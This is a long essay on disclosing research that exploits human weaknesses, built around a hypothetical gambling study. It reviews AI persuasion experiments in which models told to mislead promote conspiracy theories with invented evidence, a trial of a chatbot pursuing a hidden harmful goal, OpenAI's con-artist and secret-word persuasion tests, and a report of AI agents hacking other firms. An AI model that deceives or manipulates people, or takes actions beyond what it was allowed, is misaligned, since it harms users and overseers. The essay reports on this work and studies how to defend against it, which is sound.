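Coordinated disclosure relies on one responsible maker, a fix, a way to distribute it, and a delay too short for many attackers to find the flaw themselves. The PHP developers had the first three, so they could still protect many users after the flaw became public.

The PHP Foundation accepted blame for its delay, and the security team began to change how it makes decisions. If the gambling team published its wording, no equivalent body would feel the same pressure, because nobody is responsible for fixing how people respond to temptation. The publicity might embarrass a bookmaker that used the wording, but the bookmaker would lose income by stopping. Arora and colleagues studied companies whose customers wanted the flaw gone, so their result is weak evidence about companies that profit from a flaw.

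The PHP developers struggled to find a fix that would not break programs that relied on the old behaviour. Their first fix was incomplete, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a second attempt among the November patches. People also rely on some of the traits that make them vulnerable, such as trust in a familiar voice.

Even software fixes are hard to distribute. Cisco's security researchers estimate that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). An administrator who does install the patch protects every visitor to a site, but a recovering gambler has to learn a defence and remember it during a craving, and someone who starts gambling next year will have missed the warning.

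It is also hard to know how long an embargo would be safe. A large bookmaker may already have found the wording and has no reason to report it. Security companies saw attempts to exploit the PHP flaws because attacks on servers leave traces, but a private message that tempts someone back to betting looks much like any other advert. The gambling team might therefore never learn that others had found the same wording.

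### Whom to notify

There is no obvious party to notify about realistic fake video, so the Partnership on AI suggests telling researchers who work on detection. But anyone can claim to be such a researcher, so someone would have to check the claims, and those turned away might complain of gatekeeping. A team also can't easily search for the right people without revealing that it has found something.

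The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) notes that security and biosecurity researchers routinely handle dangerous information and have norms for publishing it, while AI researchers have had less time to develop such norms because their field has advanced so fast. More time would help, but researchers would still have no single maker to notify. The gambling team, for example, would have at least five candidates.

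| Whom to tell | What they could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's provider | Block the prediction and the wording in its own product | Has no control over other chatbots or over email |
| Platforms that carry messages or adverts | Restrict adverts aimed at people who have stopped gambling | May earn money from those adverts |
| A gambling regulator | Forbid bookmakers to use the method | May need months and a public consultation |
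| Clinicians | Prepare patients for this kind of message | Too numerous to keep a secret reliably |
| People at risk | Block senders and ask for help | Telling all of them amounts to publishing |

The provider is the easiest to reach and can act soonest. Platforms can sometimes do more. For example, Facebook stopped showing Likes publicly, which no individual researcher or clinic could have done.

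Unlike the provider, a regulator has power over the most likely attackers. It could demand a bookmaker's records to find out whether the firm already uses similar wording. But it would probably have to explain any new rule in public, and a rule that described the forbidden wording precisely would make that wording public.

Disclosing the result to clinicians under embargo is difficult because many people would have to stay silent. If the team told 30 clinics and each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the result, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45% (1 − 0.98^30). The team could instead ask one professional body to prepare advice for patients and send it to clinics only when the embargo ends.

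People at risk have the strongest claim to know, because they would lose money. The team can reach the participants in its own study, but it has no private way to reach everyone else who has given up gambling. It could still ask a few people in recovery to help decide what a warning should say. A warning that repeats the wording might cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

### A disclosure to four AI companies

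Staab, Vero and colleagues notified AI companies before publishing *Beyond Memorization* (2023), which measured how well language models infer personal traits from online comments. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including location, income and relationship status. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time.

The models relied on small clues. In one invented example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre. The 85% figure should be treated with some caution because the researchers did not know the users' real traits. They counted an answer as right if it matched what human readers had inferred from the same comments, and those readers could also use search engines and the names of the forums.

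Staab and colleagues contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publication and shared all their data. They report "an active discussion" but no fix, and they do not mention an embargo. In their tests, Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals may have been unrelated to privacy, since they concerned comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence.

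It is not clear what a complete fix would have been. A model uses the same skill to infer that someone lives in Melbourne as it does to understand an ordinary message. A provider can train its model to refuse obvious requests for a stranger's traits, but anyone who had already downloaded Meta's Llama 2 could keep using it unchanged. Users could not easily protect themselves either. Standard software for removing personal details reduced GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location only from about 86% to about 55%.

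Staab and colleagues released their code and prompts but withheld the Reddit data, offering 525 invented examples instead. They argued that such profiling was already possible and that raising awareness was a necessary first step. In 2024, the same group published a method that uses language models to rewrite texts so that the writers' traits are harder to guess. The researchers who found the problem were therefore also working on a repair, which a security researcher would normally expect a product's maker to do.

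Their notice to the companies took little effort and may have been useful, but it was not full coordinated disclosure. The parties had no agreed fix to wait for, so there was no obvious date when publication would become safer.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Since then, researchers have tried to build a proper system for reporting flaws in AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems and drew on consultations with 49 experts. It found that many AI researchers did not know where to report a flaw. Someone who found the same flaw in several companies' models often had to fill in a different form for each, and there was little sign that companies passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues consider AI "decades behind" software in this respect.

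Of the four company forms in the comparison, three accepted only reports of vulnerabilities and one accepted only reports of safety incidents. A team that discovers a psychological weakness that a chatbot exploits could therefore find that no company form clearly covers it.

Proposals by Longpre and a larger group in 2025 took a broader view of what counts as a flaw. FLARE-AI, a free online form, follows that approach. People can use it to report any behaviour that violates a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. An early question on the form is whether the flaw has already harmed people, rights, property or infrastructure. Psychological harm is not listed, but it fits under harm to people.

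The person reporting can then send one report to many AI companies, security agencies and public databases of flaws. When the report names a model, the software suggests its developer and other suitable recipients. This solves much of the problem of notifying several makers, but only for flaws in AI systems. The list of recipients is not designed to include addiction clinics or gambling regulators, and Longpre and colleagues say they do not format reports for particular regulators.

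### Where the gambling team's report would stop

The gambling team could file a FLARE-AI report because a chatbot predicts relapses and produces the wording. The team would have to answer yes when asked whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. If the wording caused any participant to bet again, the team would also have to say that the flaw had already harmed someone.

The chatbot's provider would acknowledge the report and try to reproduce the result. To reproduce a software flaw, a security team can attack a spare server as often as it likes and then erase it. But to check whether the chatbot's wording brings people back to betting, the provider would have to send it to people who are trying to stop. The provider could safely confirm that the chatbot writes such messages, but to assess their effect it would have to rely on the researchers' data, which participants may not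 have agreed to share with a company.

The two sides could still agree on a 90-day embargo, during which the provider and other providers could stop their chatbots from making the prediction or writing the messages. These changes would be worthwhile, and the two sides could complete the procedure for this part of the finding, with a public notice and credit for the team.

Coordinated disclosure can't be completed for the gamblers' own susceptibility, because nobody can issue a fix. The team could still set a publication date, an option the Partnership on AI calls timed release. In computer security, such a date puts pressure on the maker, and customers usually get a patch when it arrives. If the gambling team published its wording on day 90, bookmakers would get a marketing tool, and people trying to stop gambling would be no better protected than on day one.

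## Whether a human weakness can be repaired

Setting a publication date makes sense if someone can repair the weakness before then. When the weakness is in people, clinics and employers can teach those at risk to resist it, companies can change the products through which others exploit it, and legislators can ban exploiting it. Researchers have tested training and product changes in large trials. There is much less evidence about bans, because regulators have only been able to enforce the main European one since August 2026.

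### Training people to spot phishing

Many employers train their staff by sending them fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks on the link sees a page explaining what they should have noticed. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, where 19,789 employees received fake emails over eight months. The hospital randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups each saw a different kind of training page after a click, while a control group saw only an error message.

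Across the ten emails in the trial, the trained employees' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. In relative terms, Ho and colleagues estimate that training made employees 9.5% less likely to click. If a repair reduced harm by the same proportion, *f* in the earlier calculation would be about 0.1.

The difference is too small to keep an attacker out of a hospital, where a single click can be enough. The same difference would matter more to people trying to stop gambling, since each bet prevented spares someone a loss. If training worked equally well for them, which this trial can't show, about 17 fewer people in 1,000 would respond to a tempting message.

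The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An attacker can therefore raise the click rate much more with better wording than an employer can lower it with training. This is a problem for the gambling team, because its exploitation result shows which wording works.

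Employees left the training page within ten seconds in more than half of the sessions, and they completed the training in only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who started one without finishing, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway. Employees also receive the training only right after they make a mistake. About 10% clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth month.

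What people learn seems to fade quickly. The hospital also required a yearly security course, and employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's scores on security quizzes returned to their old level after one month, or after four or five months. In another study they cite, training worked no better than an email warning staff that clicking would have consequences. People may benefit mainly from being reminded, and if so, the reminders have to continue.

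The trial also tested an email filter by accident. In two of the months, staff misconfigured the email system for one group of employees, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all the fake emails meant for them. This protected those employees much more than any of the lessons did, and they did not have to learn anything. But a criminal's new email may be harder for a filter to recognise than one from a training company, and phishing is still a leading cause of security breaches after 20 years of work on filters.

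### Inoculation and labels

Inoculation against misinformation is modeled on vaccination. A teacher shows people a weak example of a misleading technique and explains how it works, so that they can resist the technique later. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) in which inoculation and simple forewarning increased resistance to persuasion by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a person who has had the lesson will be more resistant than a person who has not about 60% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the lesson did nothing.

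The effect is useful, but the pooled studies predate today's chatbots, which can change their argument when someone resists. Researchers also don't know how long the effect of a single lesson lasts.

Inoculation could let a team help people guard against a weakness without publishing the exact wording that exploits it. A clinic could teach gamblers to be wary of messages that remind them of an old win without showing them the message that works best, so the team would only need to give clinics enough to build a lesson.

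Labelling AI content is easier than teaching people to guard against it. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to be labelled. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that these rules are meant to reduce deception and manipulation. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on following them.

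A label of this kind corrects a mistake about who is speaking, which is useful against a cloned voice. It is less likely to help someone who already knows they are talking to an AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss conspiracy theories with a language model. The participants knew it was an AI, but it still changed their beliefs by 12 points or more out of 100 in most versions of the experiment. People can therefore believe false things an AI tells them even when they know it is an AI. The experiment did not measure the effect of a label, because it had no comparison group that thought the model was human.

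### Changing what a chatbot will argue

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. Nearly all the theories were false.

For the first experiment, the researchers removed almost all the safeguards from a version of GPT-4o. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the difference in size could be due to chance. The model moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But people thought it gave stronger arguments and more new information when it was misleading them. Sabour and colleagues' participants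 also found manipulative chatbots helpful.

The new beliefs were easy to reverse. When the AI had argued for the theory, the researchers told people straight after the conversation that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of the model then rebutted the false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation.

These were ideal conditions for a correction, because it came within minutes and the correcting model could read the whole conversation and the first model's instructions. A chatbot's owner could arrange similar corrections for its users if it noticed the problem. A person who receives a misleading email will usually get no correction. The experiments also do not show whether a correction would still work a month later.

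The other three experiments tested whether a company could prevent the harm. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
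| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made no clear difference, since the standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the version without them. An instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced the model's success at persuading people of a theory by roughly two-thirds. The model remained about as good at talking people out of one, so OpenAI would have lost little by adding it.

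The size of this improvement is less certain than it looks. The prompt in the other experiments expressly allowed the model to invent evidence, and the researchers removed that permission when they added the instruction to be accurate. Most companies do not tell their chatbots to lie, so a chatbot with an ordinary prompt might have less room to improve. The researchers also did not register a separate plan for this experiment, and they describe its results as exploratory.

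Even when instructed to be accurate, the model could mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. An accuracy rule would not stop a chatbot from truthfully mentioning a betting shop just as someone starts to crave a bet.

GPT-5.2 resisted without extra instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. The table is a poor guide to current products because newer models have replaced the ones it covers. It is better evidence that a company can build such resistance into a powerful model, and that three other companies selling comparable models at the time had not done so for this task.

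The harm may also be smaller than the changes in belief suggest. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After they heard the case for it, the proportion rose by at most about 9 points with any model. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, but that caution would not protect a gambler, who can bet without telling anyone.

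Costello and colleagues put the conversations online for anyone to browse and printed their prompts in full, including the ones that told the models to mislead people. Printing these prompts is easier to defend than printing the gambling team's wording would be. Developers can use the prompts as a test, as they can Akbulut and colleagues' materials, and a manipulator can use them only with a model that obeys them.

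### Pointing out manipulation as it happens

A chatbot's owner can put a warning next to the manipulative sentence, whereas a general warning reaches people long before they need it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this in a trial with 488 Americans, published in October 2026. Each participant asked for advice from an AI with a hidden and harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

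About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the AI's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply. When users opened a tagged reply, they saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden goal it might serve.

Without the interface, people moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief. With it, they moved 3.3 points, 78% less. They also thought much less of the AI's ethics and intentions, but their willingness to follow its advice fell by less. They offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5%. The warnings seem to have protected many people who never argued back.

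The result depends on a condition that is hard to meet outside a laboratory. The AI had to plan its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. When the researchers tried software that worked from the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. Two human judges who read the same 100 replies agreed with each other only moderately. A company could build such an interface for its own chatbot, but nobody can yet add a reliable one to someone else's, and a company with a secret goal has no reason to reveal it.

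The researchers had also told the AI to back off when a user resisted, so a more persistent manipulator might have been more effective despite the warnings. They measured beliefs only once, at the end of a single conversation, and people may start to ignore the tags after seeing them every day, as they do with other security warnings.

### What EU law bans

The EU's AI Act bans some of the practices that these product changes are meant to prevent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the wording as amended in July 2026. To show that an AI system breaks the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish that:

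- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- it materially distorts people's behaviour, by design or in effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, on exploiting vulnerabilities, does not require deception or an impaired decision, but it has the same threshold of harm as Article 5(1)(a). Its short list of vulnerabilities (age, disability and a person's social or economic situation) may miss many of the people a chatbot can influence. In Costello and colleagues' study, which covered only conspiracy theories, age made no reliable difference to how easily people were swayed. People who trusted AI more, a trait the Act does not list, were easier to sway, and people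 who used AI often were harder to sway.

If a bookmaker's chatbot used the gambling team's wording and a man lost his rent money, a regulator could probably show significant harm. Showing this would be harder if he lost €10, even if the chatbot took €10 from each of 100,000 people. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator might try to add up the losses, but the corresponding phrase in Article 5(1)(b) mentions only individuals.

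The regulator would also need to show that he would not have placed the bet anyway, which is hard to prove for a man with a history of gambling. A controlled experiment could show that the wording brings more people back to betting than an ordinary message does, as the gambling team found. That result could be useful evidence against a bookmaker, though it could not prove what caused one man's bet. The regulator would need the wording and the data, but could get both from the team in confidence.

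The ban still allows researchers to study manipulation. The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The gambling team would be covered by these exemptions if it studied a purpose-built chatbot in a laboratory, but might lose that protection if it tried the wording on a real betting app's customers.

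Free and open-source systems have their own exemption, but it does not cover practices banned by Article 5. If the team released its relapse predictor under an open-source licence and a bookmaker used it to exploit people, the ban would still apply to the bookmaker.

### How the ban has worked so far

The bans took effect in February 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, with the lower limit applying to smaller businesses. A fine that large could make manipulation unprofitable for a bookmaker that thought it was likely to be caught.

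The Commission's AI Office is responsible for chatbots whose provider also makes the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. It has opened a complaint tool for the systems it supervises, which the gambling team could use to report a major company's chatbot. A national authority would usually handle a bookmaker's own chatbot built on another company's model. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but by March 2026 the Commission's public list had national contact points for only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

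In its May 2026 *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, the European Commission acknowledged a "lack of practical experience" with the bans. It thought Article 5 might cover the most harmful self-help chatbots, addictive designs and AI-assisted scams. Scams would have to involve significant financial harm and a plausible causal link to the AI system. The Commission left the threshold for significant harm to national practice.

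National authorities have begun checking for banned AI practices. *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) reports that Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has completed its first inspections, including some in telemarketing. That sector is a sensible place to look because its sellers profit directly from persuading people one at a time.

The best-known investigation, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October, concerns hacking. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this. They will probably argue more about whether a chatbot appreciably impaired someone's judgement, because that is harder to establish than a break-in,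 which leaves evidence investigators can examine.

Legislators can act quickly when a harm is easy to recognise. In May the Commission reported that Article 5 did not cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The July amendments closed this gap, and the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* marked the start of the ban in December. Legislators were already revising the Act for other reasons, which must have helped.

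The new ban also puts more responsibility on the companies that make the products. A company can break it by selling a system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the system is meant for something else. Article 5 has no similar clause on manipulation. If it did, a company might have to add protections like the accuracy instruction before anyone could prove that its chatbot had harmed a particular person. The closest the Act comes to such a clause is in its separate rules for the most advanced models, whose makers must address the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation.

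### What a repair does not reach

Shevlane and Dafoe's claim that social habits are harder to change than code fits the phishing trial well. It fits chatbots less well, because a chatbot's owner can change what it says to every user. The users remain just as susceptible, but that chatbot stops exploiting their weakness. A company can make this repair after being told privately, so the chance of a repair is a good reason to tell companies about a weakness but a weaker reason to publish the details. Training and legislation depend more on publicity, although publishing the finding without the details may be enough for both.

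Changing a product works best as a repair when the person at risk is the one who chose it. If a man who has given up betting talks to a chatbot every evening, its owner can protect him by changing it. But a fraudster who wants a tool for writing messages will just use a different one. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, someone whom GPT-5.2 refused could have got what they wanted from any of the other three models.

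Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the harm from the gambling team's wording would come through chatbots, whose owners could block 80% of it. The other 60% would come through email and phone calls, where training people would prevent 10% of it. Together, these repairs would prevent 38% of the harm, with 32 percentage points coming from blocking and 6 from training. But if half of the blocked harm moved to email, where training again prevented 10% of it, the total prevented would fall to about 24%.

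Openly available models are harder to control, because anyone can train the safeguards out of their own copy. Pressure on the large companies would not change a copy on a fraudster's own computer. The version of GPT-4o without safeguards shows what such a model can do. It argued for conspiracy theories almost every time and was not noticeably less persuasive than the standard model.

The EU's AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a state's covert influence campaign might escape it. The Act does apply to a foreign company whose AI output is used in the EU, but a fine won't deter a criminal the authorities can't find.

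Article 5 also covers only AI systems. A bookmaker that copied the wording from the team's paper into an ordinary email, without using AI to write it or choose its recipients, would not break the ban. Consumer law might still apply, since the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices do not depend on the technology. But a regulator would first have to learn of the email, and the people who know it worked are the bookmaker and the customers who went back to betting.

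## Staged release of language models

A bookmaker could copy the wording from the team's paper only if the team published it, so the team could release the safer parts of its work first and decide about the rest later. This practice is called staged release. OpenAI made it well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs of English.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

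OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models usually write more convincingly. OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's reasons for staging the release. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. Staging gave it nine months to study the risks and let it use what it learned from one version to decide about releasing the next. It also hoped that the public would become warier of what they read in that time.

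Between stages, OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the model, some under a legal agreement. At Cornell University, Kreps and McCain used it to continue real news articles and selected the most readable results. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two largest versions, which was similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picked stories, moving to the largest version again made less difference than the previous increase in size, which weakened the case for withholding the full model.

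### What OpenAI could see between stages

OpenAI also looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage, but they showed little technical understanding and had mostly lost interest by mid-May. OpenAI found only a few explicit plans and no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. In November, it reported "minimal evidence of misuse".

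This method was good at finding amateurs, who talk in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss sophisticated criminals and state-backed groups, which have more resources and more reason to stay quiet. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Also, before November, OpenAI was mostly watching what people did with the weaker versions, and a propagandist who found those useless might still have wanted the full model.

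How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If *m* is the chance of misuse before anyone looks and *d* is the chance that monitoring would detect it, the chance of misuse after a search that finds nothing is:

*m*(1 − *d*) / (*m*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *m*)

Suppose the initial chance of misuse is 50%. If monitoring would catch misuse nine times in ten, finding none lowers that chance to about 9%. If monitoring would catch it only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 47%. OpenAI's failure to find misuse on the forums it monitored was therefore decent evidence that amateurs weren't misusing the model, but very weak evidence that intelligence agencies weren't.

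Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staging had mainly affected people with low or moderate skills. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that withholding an artefact hinders amateurs more than experts. Staging therefore worked best against the same people as monitoring did, and neither did much against the most capable.

### The Grover team's case for release

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that withholding such models could leave defenders worse off. The paper introduced Grover, a model as large as the full GPT-2 that could write a whole news article from a headline. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda websites, readers rated the new versions more trustworthy than the originals, at 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19.

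The team then tested which program could best tell Grover's articles from human ones. A version of Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best alternative. Zellers and colleagues concluded that defenders needed access to strong text generators. They also estimated that training the largest Grover cost about $25,000, which many adversaries could afford, so secrecy would not keep such models from them.

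Part of Grover's lead came from its size, because the largest Grover had over four times as many parameters as any rival. When Grover and GPT-2 each had 355 million parameters, Grover's lead was smaller but still clear, with scores of about 80% and 70% against the largest Grover's articles.

Solaiman and colleagues replied that releasing a generator also enables misuse, and that no detector is perfect. They had trained a detector from RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it recognised text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. Training such a detector requires examples of the generator's text, which a developer can release without the generator. OpenAI had published sample texts from all four versions of GPT-2 in May, six months before it released the full model.

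Some of the Grover results also support staging. A detector trained on no more than a few hundred articles from the largest Grover was about as accurate as guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover to its training data raised its accuracy to around 78%. Defenders can therefore use a weaker model to start preparing for a more powerful one, as OpenAI hoped they would. Zellers and colleagues were also cautious, and gave their models to researchers first.

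### The replication by two students

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full GPT-2, three months before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2* reports that neither student had worked on language models before. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000. The paper argues that many other people could replicate GPT-2 and, citing the Grover study, that defenders needed the model.

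They had also adapted Grover's code. The Grover team's decision to publish it had therefore made it easier to reproduce what OpenAI was withholding, and OpenAI could do nothing about that.

OpenAI had kept its training data private, so graduate students at Brown University rebuilt it from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and released the result as OpenWebText. According to the university's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month four years later.

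Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His decision is a small piece of evidence against the view that someone will always publish. It didn't protect anyone for long, though, because a single public copy made the model available to everyone.

The two sides also had trouble communicating. The Brown team tried several times to ask OpenAI about technical details, without success. OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far the replications had got, which it needed to know to judge how much its restraint was achieving.

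Staged release kept a full-sized GPT-2 from the public for about six months, and reproducing one has since become far cheaper. By 2024, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024). Withholding a model delays public access, and the benefit depends on what other people do during the delay.

### Other ways to hold work back

Staged release is one of several schedules that the Partnership on AI describes. The table applies them to the gambling team.

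| Schedule | When the researcher releases the work | Gambling example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | When protective measures are in place | The prompts, once the main chatbots refuse them |
| Staged | In steps, starting with a less capable version | A crude relapse predictor, then the accurate one |
| Evented | When an outside event makes it sensible | The full paper, if a rival team is about to publish |
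| Timed | On a date announced in advance | The prompts, on 1 June next year |
| Periodic evaluation | Perhaps never, but the researcher sets dates to reconsider | A decision about the wording every six months |

Researchers who delay publishing a paper can lose credit for the discovery. The Partnership on AI suggests that they publish a cryptographic hash of the paper in the meantime, a short code computed from its text. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but once the paper is public, anyone can use it to check that the researchers had written the paper by the time they published the hash.

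A team can also limit who gets the work. It might require people to apply and sign an agreement not to share it, or it might keep a model on its own server and let approved users send it questions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. Outside auditors could then criticise a model without worrying that its developer would deny them access to the next one.

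A developer can delay the next stage of a release but can't return to an earlier one, and limited access can fail quickly. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Persuasion as a reason to withhold a model

OpenAI now keeps its most powerful models on its own servers, so it has to decide when a model is safe enough to offer as a service. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of dangerous capability: cybersecurity, weapons, autonomy and persuasion. The highest level for persuasion described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, which is close to the definition of exploiting a human vulnerability.

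Persuasion still counted in February 2025, when OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates it "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which the company allowed itself to release a model. The rating drew on three tests:

- Human judges compared the model's arguments with those that people had posted on a Reddit debating forum. A typical argument from the model beat roughly 80–90% of the human ones.
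- The model played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o, which played the victim. It received a payment 36% of the time.
- The model tried to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word and succeeded 24% of the time.

The second and third tests used chatbots in place of human targets. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots are poor substitutes for people because they are too easily persuaded, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model would deceive a person. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its methods because the real influence campaigns it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence.

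OpenAI also argued that deep research was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion. This argument is reasonable for political propaganda but less so for fraud, where the money stolen from one wealthy victim can cover the cost of a lot of computing.

Some early coverage overstated the role of persuasion in OpenAI's decision about whether to offer deep research through its API, the interface that lets other companies build a model into their own products. OpenAI's paper had seemed to link that decision to its persuasion research. OpenAI then told TechCrunch that the wording was a mistake and the two were separate, and it corrected the paper. The episode is therefore not an example of a company withholding a model because it was too persuasive.

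Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts a harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the criteria and that many of the problems it poses needed solutions from society as a whole. The company said it would rely instead on its rules against political manipulation and on investigating misuse.

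A gambling chatbot could do enormous harm without reaching OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If it cost each of a million people $10,000, the total would be $10 billion, a small fraction of that threshold. OpenAI's decision therefore doesn't mean that the company considered persuasion harmless.

One critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Another researcher found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society had to deal with much of the problem but thought OpenAI still had to do its part. His argument is stronger because, although a company can't teach the public to resist manipulation, Costello and colleagues' results show that it can build a model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories.

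OpenAI has since put manipulation back on its list of risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to comply with laws in California and the EU, covers harmful manipulation along with hacking, weapons and loss of control, but OpenAI has set risk levels only for the other three. The company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

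A company that runs a model on its own servers can examine the conversations, so it can monitor use far more closely than OpenAI could with GPT-2. It might notice hundreds of accounts producing the same propaganda, but it would be much less likely to notice a bookmaker's chatbot that truthfully mentions a new offer when a customer is least able to resist it.

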